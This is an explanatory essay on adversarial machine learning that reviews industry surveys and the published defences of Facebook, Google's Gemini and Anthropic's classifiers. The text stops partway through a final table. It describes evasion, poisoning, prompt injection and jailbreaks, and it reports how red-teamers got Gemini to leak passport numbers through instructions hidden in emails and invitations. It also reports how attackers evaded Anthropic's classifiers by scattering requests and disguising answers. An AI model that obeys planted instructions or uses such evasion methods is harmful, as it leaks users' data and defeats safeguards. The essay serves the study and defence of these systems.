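# Are attackers ahead of defenders and researchers in adversarial machine learning?

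## The argument and the terms it uses

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. The research dates back at least to 2004, when academics showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter. It grew very fast after 2013, when two groups independently found a general way to calculate inputs that make a neural network fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

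Those papers come mostly from white-hat researchers, who look for attacks in order to publish or report them, whether at a university, in a company or on their own. An attacker is someone who attacks a deployed system without permission, for gain or to cause harm, such as a criminal, a state agency or a rival firm. Attackers rarely write papers, so we cannot tell from the size of the literature whether they know things that researchers do not.

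A phishing page imitates a real web page, such as a bank's login screen, to collect passwords. A security company runs software that checks a screenshot of each page for a familiar logo near a password box. The phisher crops or blurs the logo, or writes "Passwrd" above the box. A hurried customer still thinks she is looking at her bank's page, but the software can no longer extract the company's name, and its verdict becomes uncertain. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports pages like this in the logs of a commercial detector.

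The model is the part of the detector that learns from examples. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit the training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and this detector had several. One matched logos to companies, another compared pages visually, and another found input forms. They were part of a larger system that turned their outputs into a single score, blocked or allowed most pages automatically, and sent the doubtful ones to human analysts.

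A system can act correctly even when its model makes a mistake. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, gives the example of a car whose camera model labels a doctored stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The car may still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic. A system can also fail when its model labels an image correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that resizes images before the model receives them. Resizing turns the attacker's picture into a different one, which the model labels correctly, but the system is still wrong about what the attacker sent.

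The phisher wants passwords and cares about the classifier only as an obstacle. The company wants to block phishing pages without blocking real banks, at a cost it can afford. Apruzzese and colleagues see this mainly as a matter of economics, in which a defence costs money and works by making the attack more expensive.

### Kinds of attack

The phisher is attempting **evasion**, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered for this purpose, often by calculation and often so slightly that a person would not notice. The best-known way to calculate one is a gradient-based attack. For an image, the gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the model's error rises as that value increases. In the simplest version the attacker shifts every value by the same small amount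 ε in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and L the model's error. Stronger versions repeat the step many times and keep the total change within a limit. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead changes the pixels to make that label more likely. Lohn did this to a photograph of a university building. A standard classifier labelled the original "castle" with 85.8% confidence and the altered version "triceratops" with 99.9%, though the two looked the same to the eye. The attack needed no more than 20 lines of code and took about a second to run.

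**Poisoning** is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker distributes a harmless program that resembles malware they plan to release. An antivirus model trains on the program, learns to treat similar code as safe, and later lets the malware through.

**Model extraction** is copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to test other attacks in private.

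Language models have brought two more kinds of attack. **Prompt injection** places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. For example, a line hidden in a web page might tell an assistant to forward the user's emails. A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues mention one that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which got a chatbot to answer a prompt it refused when the word was typed normally.

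### What the attacker knows

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, divides an attacker's possible knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four and can calculate gradients directly.

An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows which features the target model uses, and perhaps the type of algorithm, and has to estimate the rest. The usual method is to gather similar data, train a substitute model, calculate adversarial examples against it and try them on the target, where they often work too.

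An attacker with zero knowledge can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that the term "zero knowledge" is an exaggeration, because even this attacker knows what the system is for and can guess what sort of data trained it and which changes might matter. Laboratory methods for this setting have become efficient, and Vassilev and colleagues report that the best need fewer than 1,000 queries in most cases. Outside the laboratory, answers can be slow. A phisher who wanted to test a page against the commercial detector would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

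Many papers call these three situations white-box, grey-box and black-box. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the terms because papers use them so inconsistently. For example, an attacker who lacks the training data is called white-box in one paper but would be grey-box in another. The labels also tend to describe only what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about how inputs are processed before reaching it has only limited knowledge of the system.

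An **adaptive attack** is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Researchers treat it as the proper test of a new defence, because resisting attacks designed without regard to the defence proves little.

### The argument

Some organisations have their own staff, data and budget for securing machine learning. These are the well-resourced defenders. The wider market is everyone who builds or uses machine learning, and most of it has no such staff. With those two terms the argument runs as follows:

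1. The firms whose defences are best known, such as Google and Tesla, are unusually capable.
2. Most organisations are much less protected.
3. Defenders must ship a product by a certain date, while attackers can wait.
4. Attackers do not publish what they find.
5. So attackers may be ahead of white-hat researchers.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. It is assembled from separate claims, some better supported than others. The claim that the wider market is weak has the clearest source. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an interview study of 28 organisations, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report that most lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They also name Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies that had invested heavily in machine learning and had already faced attacks. But they do not claim that these firms defend themselves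 unusually well, so their study is not a source for the first premise.

Lohn comes closest to the argument about time, writing that attackers can generally move faster than defenders and that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. This point concerns speed and cost, and would hold even if nobody had a deadline. Apruzzese and colleagues come close to the argument about secrecy. They could not tell for certain from an altered page how the phisher had made it, and they remark that only asking the attacker would settle it. An attacker's method can therefore stay hidden even when the result is in the defender's logs.

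The premises show only that attackers may be ahead, and whether they are likely to be depends on evidence about what attackers do. Weak defences help attackers succeed without making them more knowledgeable, and could even give them less reason to learn. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detection. A criminal can reason the same way and use those common attacks instead of inventing new ones. Freedom from deadlines would give an attacker time, but not skill or motive. Secrecy would explain why outsiders had failed to notice a lead, but it is not evidence that one exists.

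### Comparing methods and comparing people

People often confuse two claims here. The first, "attack is ahead of defence", compares methods. Lohn made this claim in 2020 when he wrote "Defenders appear to be losing" and described a game of whack-a-mole in which somebody defeats each new defence soon after it appears. Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe published defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. They cite one pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another team whose adaptive attacks got around thirteen defences.

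Everyone in that history is a researcher. Academics developed the gradient-based attack and proposed most of the defences, which other academics then broke. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 72% of 88 papers on machine learning security at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 concentrated on attacks. When one research group breaks another's defence, attacks move further ahead of defences, even if criminals have learned nothing new.

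The claim that attackers are ahead of researchers compares two groups of people, and it can be true or false regardless of whether attack methods are ahead of defences. If researchers found every attack first, attack methods could be far ahead of defences while attackers were behind the published research. Alternatively, published defences might hold against every published attack while a state agency had an unpublished one that beat them all. The long record of broken defences is therefore weak evidence about attackers' private knowledge, though it does show that an attacker who reads the literature can find many attacks that have worked.

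### Three kinds of lead

Being "ahead" can itself mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

A **technique lead** exists when attackers know a method that no researcher has published. Good evidence for one would be an attack tool, recovered from an incident or leaked by an insider, that used a method absent from the literature at the time. A single such tool would prove the lead for that method. Evidence against a lead would be a long run of investigated incidents, including attacks on valuable and well-defended targets, in which every method was already public. However long the run, it could not rule out a method that investigators had failed to recognise. Because the definition counts only published research, attackers may have a technique lead even when a company's security team knows the method from its own logs but has not disclosed it.

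Attackers have a **timing lead** when they used a method before researchers published it. A log entry or malware sample older than the first paper is evidence of a timing lead, while a paper older than any recorded use suggests there wasn't one. Publication dates are usually reliable, but attackers may have used a method long before the earliest recorded use, so the record will tend to understate how often they came first. When a researcher publishes a method that attackers were already using in secret, the attackers' technique lead ends and only the timing lead remains. Past timing leads are therefore among the better guides to how many secret methods might exist now.

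An **operational lead** means that attackers succeed against deployed systems, whether or not their methods are new. Evidence for it includes stolen money, stolen passwords and malicious files that reached their targets. A high failure rate is evidence against it, especially if attackers give up because attempts are no longer worthwhile. Measuring it properly requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and defenders seldom release both. The same attacker may have an operational lead over most of the market but not over a well-resourced defender.

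The phishing page shows how much these can differ. Cropping and blurring a logo are tricks against optical character recognition, software that extracts text from images. Biggio and Roli trace the contest to 2005, when spammers began putting their messages inside images to get past text filters. Filter makers added character recognition, and spammers responded with noise patterns much like those in CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The spammers of 2005 may have had a timing lead, but the phishers whose pages Apruzzese and colleagues examined in 2022 did not, because researchers had been publishing on such tricks for more than a decade. Nothing about the pages required an unpublished method. Even if a phisher calculated the blur with gradients, which Apruzzese and colleagues cannot rule out, that technique had been public since 2013.

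Yet a commercial detector had marked the pages as uncertain, and the authors conclude that real phishers evade such systems "with some degree of success". The degree is unclear, because the detector passed the pages to analysts, who may have caught every one. But if even one page with a cropped logo got through and collected passwords, the phisher beat a deployed system with a publicly known trick. That phisher had an operational lead without a technique lead or a timing lead.

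## Whether Google and Tesla represent the organisations that use machine learning

Unlike most organisations, the company behind the phishing detector sold security. The argument's first two premises are that Google and Tesla are unusually capable defenders and that most organisations are much less protected. Most of the evidence on ordinary organisations comes from asking their staff, so it is better evidence of what people know and do about attacks on their models than of how well those models would withstand attack.

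### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published their interviews with 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Twenty-two worked in fields they considered security-sensitive, such as cybersecurity, health care, government and finance. The other six worked in fields ranging from publishing to food processing.

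All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and found attacks on models "futuristic" by comparison.

The study gives two versions of its main figure. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the findings, it is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not give a satisfactory answer. A table also lists 22 organisations that did not secure their systems and three that did. The introduction may count the three government organisations as lacking tools, but the authors don't explain. The difference hardly matters, since the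 two versions give 89% and 88%. Even if all three government organisations were well protected, 22 of 28 would still be 79%. Two other tables, on sectors and on the attacks that organisations feared most, each add up to 29 rather than 28, so small differences between the study's figures deserve little weight.

The organisations in the sample are probably better protected than the wider market. The sample has no start-ups, leans heavily towards security-sensitive fields, and was limited to organisations whose investment in machine learning was relatively mature. Everyone interviewed already knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a process for catching security flaws during software development. If nearly nine in ten of these organisations lacked tools, the proportion among all users of machine learning was probably higher.

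The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they found the organisations in their study, and those that wanted help may have been more willing to talk to Microsoft. This is only a possibility, whereas the paper reports the tilt towards security-minded organisations.

The interviews also show how little Google and Tesla resemble the other organisations. Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks, libraries of ready-made code for training, and only two built their systems from scratch. Ten relied on hosted services, where the customer sends inputs to a provider's model and gets answers back. The paper names Google as one of these providers, which makes it a supplier to many organisations rather than a peer.

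Tesla is also unusual, because it makes cars. Research on fooling a Tesla's cameras concerns adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a doctored stop sign. None of the 28 organisations interviewed chose these as the attack that would hurt them most. The interviewers suggest that this was because none of the organisations had products like cars or drones.

This supports half of the first premise. Google and Tesla are unusual in what they build, and only a small minority of organisations had staff for this work in 2020. The study did not measure whether their defences work better, which is the other half of the premise.

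### What later studies added

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners rather than organisations, using an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers excluded students. The questionnaire briefly explained four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (recovering training data from a model) and impersonation (getting a model to take one person for another). Even with the explanations, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the attacks.

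About two thirds of the respondents rated securing their models as important or very important, but this rating was almost unrelated to their familiarity with attacks and defences. Its correlation with an awareness score based on that familiarity was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Years of experience with machine learning had the strongest correlation with awareness, at 0.36. The respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew that the survey was about security and privacy, and the paper acknowledges that this may have attracted people who were already interested. The true share of practitioners who had heard of none of the attacks was therefore probably above 24%.

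Boenisch and colleagues also expected people at larger companies to be more aware, but found no significant difference. With 83 people spread over nine bands of company size, they could have detected only a large difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who builds models at a big firm knows how to protect them. Big firms' advantage may be that they can pay for specialists.

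Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, studied the start-ups that the Microsoft team had left out. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attack might come from. They also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. If big companies are generally this reluctant, outsiders will find it hard to learn how secure the best-defended ones are.

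Four of the 15 participants thought attacks on their models were somebody else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out. Several confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. For example, one participant considering evasion began to talk about which cryptographic keys the company used, although an attacker who can submit inputs doesn't need a key.

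The same interviews suggest that a yes-or-no question can miss protections that companies already have. Eight interviewees described something that would make their model harder to attack, often without thinking of it as a defence. Three had people checking the model's work for reasons unrelated to security. Others regularly retrained their models to improve them, which can also spoil an attack prepared against the old version. Such a company could truthfully answer that it did not secure its models and still be harder to attack than it realised. But it may also drop one of these steps to save money, because it does not know that the step protects it.

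In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why organisations do so little. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork with an advertisement that didn't mention security. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it.

Part of the explanation is that the interviewees learned what their projects, clients and training courses required, and attacks on models almost never came up. The exception was a data scientist in military intelligence, whose team regularly faced such attacks and had to convince its own data suppliers that the attacks were real.

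Few could judge their risk either. Only one interviewee had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. An attacker who can send queries to a model can often use adversarial examples against it. One interviewee, whose company let outsiders send queries to its models, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems first.

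Responsibility was just as unclear. Only one person knew of a team dedicated to the problem. Others assigned it to the security department, the web developers or the owner of the company. The people who collected data often did not know what the model builders did with it, and the model builders did not know how others had gathered it, so nobody could trace an attack through the whole system.

Even interviewees who liked the idea of a defence expected other priorities to come first. The military data scientist thought an organisation would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Someone who had built financial models said a bank would not accept lower accuracy, because errors cost it money. None of the 21 knew of a ready-made tool for defending a model, although in 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed three toolkits for testing models against attacks.

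Mink and colleagues studied only 21 freelancers, so their study cannot show how common these problems are, nor did they set out to measure that. The study is more useful for the causes it identifies. Publicity about attacks would eventually remove ignorance, but unassigned responsibility and a lack of budget could last much longer.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) is the most recent of these studies, but its evidence on industry is thin and probably older than the publication date suggests. It comes from a ten-minute online survey of twelve professionals, some of whom the researchers found at a 2023 conference. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Respondents with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a machine-learning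 background made no statistically significant difference.

That fits the idea that the two professions rarely meet, but twelve people are too few to establish it. One of the two tests for a machine-learning background had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so one or two different answers might have made the result significant.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, nearly all of whom had taken part in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from the contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The students described themselves as security enthusiasts, so students in general had probably learned even less about adversarial machine learning from such contests.

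*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) also reports low awareness among practitioners, but it is a literature review that relies on the work of Boenisch, Bieringer and their colleagues, so its evidence is older than its publication date suggests. Together the interviews and questionnaires are good evidence that deliberate defence was rare in the early 2020s, but they do not show what share of organisations test their AI systems in 2026. Some will have started since, though the obstacles that Mink and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt that most have.

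### Protection that comes with a bought model

Google's security staff protect the models it rents out, so an organisation that rents one doesn't need similar staff of its own. If most organisations get their models from a few large providers, the wider market may be much better protected than those organisations' own staff could make it.

How far this was true in 2020 depends on what the organisations were using. The sixteen that used a framework still trained their own models, and using a large company's training code does not make a model hard to fool. However, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected the popular frameworks to be secure against attacks on models, as they would expect of other software from Google or Facebook. Only the ten organisations that used hosted services could clearly inherit a provider's protection. That share is probably higher now,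 since few organisations can afford to train their own large language model.

These customers inherit whatever resistance to attack the provider has trained into the model, such as a language model's refusal of dangerous requests or an image classifier's ability to withstand small changes to its input. When the provider improves the model, every customer gets the improvement at once, including companies that have never heard of adversarial machine learning.

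Organisations that build on a shared model also inherit its weaknesses. An attack that works on the model may work on many of the products built on it, and an attacker can often open an account with the provider and practise there without the victim seeing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) mentions a similar problem in computer vision. So many systems start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of images, that an attacker can easily guess some details of how a system was built.

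A provider's protections do not cover what customers add themselves, such as the permissions they give an assistant. The provider can train its model to ignore prompt injections, but training sometimes fails. When it does, the risk to anyone's mail depends on whether the customer gave the assistant access to the mailbox and whether a person has to approve each message.

Organisations also add data to the cloud services they use. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed a start-up employee who was not worried about poisoning, because an attacker "would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". They point out that poisoned data would arrive with the material that users upload. The attacker would not need to break into the infrastructure, and securing it would not keep the poisoned data out.

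The surrounding software also belongs to the customer, and a mistake there can undo the provider's work. Raff and colleagues describe a facial-recognition service whose code and training data were open to anyone because of a misconfigured web service. An attacker could have used them to calculate attacks with nearly full knowledge of the model. Making the model more resistant to attacks would not have prevented the leak.

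Customers do not always make these distinctions. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it used hosted services and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that they would look for defences in Google's cloud because they ran their model there.

Many experts would agree that providers should carry much of the burden. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other rule-makers the most responsible. The survey covered AI risks of every sort, so it is only indirect evidence here. Even a provider with the greatest responsibility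 does not decide which mailboxes its customers connect.

The second premise is therefore too broad. A small company that uses Google's model may have a model that resists attack as well as Google's does, but the company's permissions, data and software may still be as weak as the interviews suggest. These studies leave unclear how much protection customers get from a provider's model, because the interviewers spoke to customers and not to providers.

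### Undefended models and exposed ones

An organisation without defences may also be safe because nobody would gain much by attacking its models. Raff and colleagues argue that this is true of most real-world applications. They call a model robust if an outsider cannot reliably control its behaviour. Training a robust model can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. The model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, which affects the company every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

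Their reasoning starts with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models do equally well when

z = A · p

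In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets all 100 attacks and 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, which makes 595 errors. A robust model makes the same number of errors if its accuracy is 94.05%, which is 0.95 percentage points lower. If it is any less accurate, the company would be better off with the ordinary model, even before counting the cost of the extra training.

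The result changes a great deal when attacks cost more than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, the customer may return the money or a court may order it back, but a fraudster may already have moved it out of reach. If each successful attack in the example cost ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model would break even at about 86% accuracy, and many more companies would find it worth having.

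Raff and colleagues also rate kinds of attack by how much an average company should worry about them. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model or none. They think theft of models or training data is possible, but that companies can manage it in other ways, such as by adding a little randomness to the model's answers. They call poisoning unrealistic in most cases. They call attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical, because someone with that much access would have easier ways to cause harm. For example, someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of calculating an alteration to the scan.

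The ratings rest on the judgement of Raff and colleagues, and they are almost the reverse of what organisations feared. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would be most damaging, poisoning and hidden backdoors got 14 votes, theft of models or information about their training data got 13, and adversarial examples got two. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fear of poisoning came partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to produce racist posts. The two studies measured different things, since an attack can be very damaging but also very unlikely. But if Raff and colleagues are right about likelihood, many organisations were worrying about the wrong attacks.

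They recommend work on robustness for an organisation that meets any one of three conditions:

- a successful attack would bring the attacker a large reward
- it supplies models that other organisations build into their own products or systems
- it is a government body or supplies one

Their case studies add two circumstances in which robust models help most: when thieves have already taken the data or the model, and when the model reaches users inside a product, where a determined attacker can take it apart.

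Antivirus software is a clear case for robustness. Cylance sold a product that combined a machine-learning detector with a list of known harmless software to prevent false alarms. Outsiders worked out the list's contents from the product and found that malicious files containing text from the list could pass as harmless. Such discoveries are valuable to attackers because malware that gets past the detector can reach every customer. Home users could buy the product, so attackers could study it for as long as they liked. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies.

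By contrast, outsiders cannot submit inputs to a model that forecasts a retailer's sales from its own records, no other company depends on it, and a wrong forecast is worth little to a criminal. An intruder who could alter the sales records could use that access more profitably in other ways. A robust version of the model would cost more and probably forecast less well. Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed built forecasting models of roughly this kind.

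The case of translation services is less clear. Researchers have copied a translation model by collecting its answers for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues are not worried, because such services cover over 100 languages. A thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to copy every pair, and might as well build a rival from scratch. This is convincing if the thief wants to compete with the whole service. But some thieves may want only one valuable pair, or a copy they can use to prepare other attacks in private, and either would take far less work.

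The argument does weaken the second premise. The seven start-up employees who doubted that attackers had the motive or ability may have been right about their own products. Companies may also match their defences to the danger. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, found that the number of defences depended on exposure to threats or on how likely people thought they were to become a target.

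But going without a defence is sound only if someone has assessed the risk. Raff and colleagues want companies to list the models they use and the plausible attacks on each. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which puts an upper limit on p. Only one of the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study had tested a model against attacks, so the others could not know which side of the break-even point they were on. Raff and colleagues also expect that as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, which would change whether going without a defence is sound.

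The organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed include ten cybersecurity organisations, four government bodies and two banks, according to their table. All sixteen plausibly meet at least one of the three conditions, if we count cybersecurity firms because their products guard other companies. Three of the government bodies gave no usable answer, which leaves thirteen. Only three organisations in the whole study said that they secured their machine-learning systems. Even if all three were among the thirteen, ten organisations that an attacker had reason to target were not securing theirs, or nine if the table's one surplus entry falls in this group. These numbers are small and date from 2020.

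## What money and staff add to a defence

Facebook can put more money and staff into defence than most organisations can. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for its parent company Meta, describe how Facebook deals with a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. In a typical research paper, this attacker faces a single classifier, which examines the picture and immediately blocks or allows it. At Facebook, the post has to get through four layers of defence, and that classifier is part of the last one.

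### Facebook's four layers

The **automation** layer checks whether a program is acting instead of a person. It covers reading as well as posting, whether or not the visitor has logged in.

The **access** layer covers any action that requires an account, such as posting. It checks whether the account holder obtained permission legitimately, because most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts.

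The **activity** layer analyses behaviour. Spammers cannot reach their goal by acting like ordinary users, so they differ in whom they contact, what mix of actions they take and how fast they act.

The **application** layer checks the content itself for violations such as nudity or hate speech. It contains the kind of model that researchers usually attack. If the other layers work, most violations that reach it are small in scale and come from real people.

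A blocked spammer sees only that the post failed. The cause could be the picture, an account that looked fake or a suspicious rate of posting, and altering the picture would help only in the first case. The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as possibly fake, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. A separate step then selects the response, which may be to remove the post, ban the user, show a CAPTCHA or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer does not control.

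This makes it hard to attack the classifier by querying it repeatedly. An attacker without inside knowledge typically makes a small change, looks at the answer and keeps the change if the answer improves. This works only if each answer reflects the latest change. Hundreds of similar posts in a short time would look automated, and Facebook's first layer would stop them before the classifier had given many answers. An attacker could spread the posts over weeks or many accounts, but the accounts would have to pass the access layer, and the attacker would still not know which layer had produced each answer.

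A 2021 competition shows how much easier the task is without these obstacles. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them. They could submit as many versions as they liked, and each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. One of them made 9,982 queries, probably by automating the work. The detectors did a different job from Facebook's, so this is not a controlled comparison.

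Apruzzese and colleagues describe the first three layers as mostly well-known security practices, some of which need no machine learning. A small company could limit how many queries each customer sends, but it would find the activity layer harder to copy because that layer depends on knowing how a very large number of users normally behave.

The description of Facebook's design does not include the share of spam that gets through. Part of the protection comes from attackers not knowing the design, and many researchers distrust defences that rely on secrecy. An attacker who learned how the layers worked would find the task easier, but would still need an account, a pattern of behaviour and a picture that all passed.

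### Google's tests of Gemini

An assistant built on a language model has to read material from strangers, so Google cannot simply keep attackers' text away from it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models. In the paper's example tasks, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden instructions to send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

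For each combination of task and private detail, the team created 2,000 fictional conversations, each with a different value for the detail. Automated attacks developed the hidden text on some of these conversations, and the team measured success on 500 others that the attacks had not used. An attempt counted as a success only if Gemini issued a valid command containing the correct detail.

The team used three main attacks. Actor-Critic has one language model suggest wording and another criticise it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several versions and drops the least promising. Beam Search adds random fragments and keeps those that make success more likely. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of the three succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and producing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

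Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on a large collection of successful attacks, each paired with a safe response. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each attack obtained a passport number. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 were adaptive.

| Task and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
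| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%, a proportional fall of a little over half. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of approximately 47%, which is the fall in percentage points. Training nearly eliminated the attack that relies on random fragments, but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, which was absent from the training examples.

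Gemini 2.5 looked much safer when Shi and colleagues reused old attacks. They tested it with 1,799 prompts containing text developed against Gemini 2.0, which had succeeded 92% of the time on that model but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18% is closer to what a criminal could expect from copying an attack on an older model. The adaptive results are a better guide to what someone could achieve by working on the new one.

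A much cheaper defence did better than the training in the hardest case. After the invitation, the team added a warning that told the model not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success on the calendar task from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, even though TAP could adapt to the warning. Gemini 2.5 revealed the passport number 6.2% of the time with the warning and 94.6% without it.

A company that rents a model could add such a warning itself if it knew how. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the invitation, had helped only slightly, and Shi and colleagues think its position was much of the reason. The warning could stop an assistant from sharing details that the user wants to share, such as a passport number for an airline booking, so Shi and colleagues expect it to be difficult to use in some products.

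All these figures are for the model alone. The public versions of Gemini have further safeguards, so attacks on them may succeed less often.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has put much of its effort into safeguards outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop the answer partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

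The purpose was to prevent universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A would-be weapon maker with little training would need many answers and could not easily tell which were wrong, so a technique that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimated from its usage logs that they spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the task. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but a bug in the surrounding software had caused it by continuing to send text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

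The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. However, the thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, while these small increases were measured on the later version, so the study does not show that a single system both withstood such attacks and was practical to use.

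Further testing then found weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden request among harmless material, or got the model to disguise its answer so that the second classifier could not interpret it without the question. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together.

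That classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the team first screened exchanges with a lighter one and passed it only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first check was a small calculation on numbers the main model already produced while writing, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the second check.

Attackers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a "serious break" means that one technique got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. A "complete break" means getting all eight answered. The last column compares the computation each safeguard needed with that of the older system.

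| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Complete breaks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
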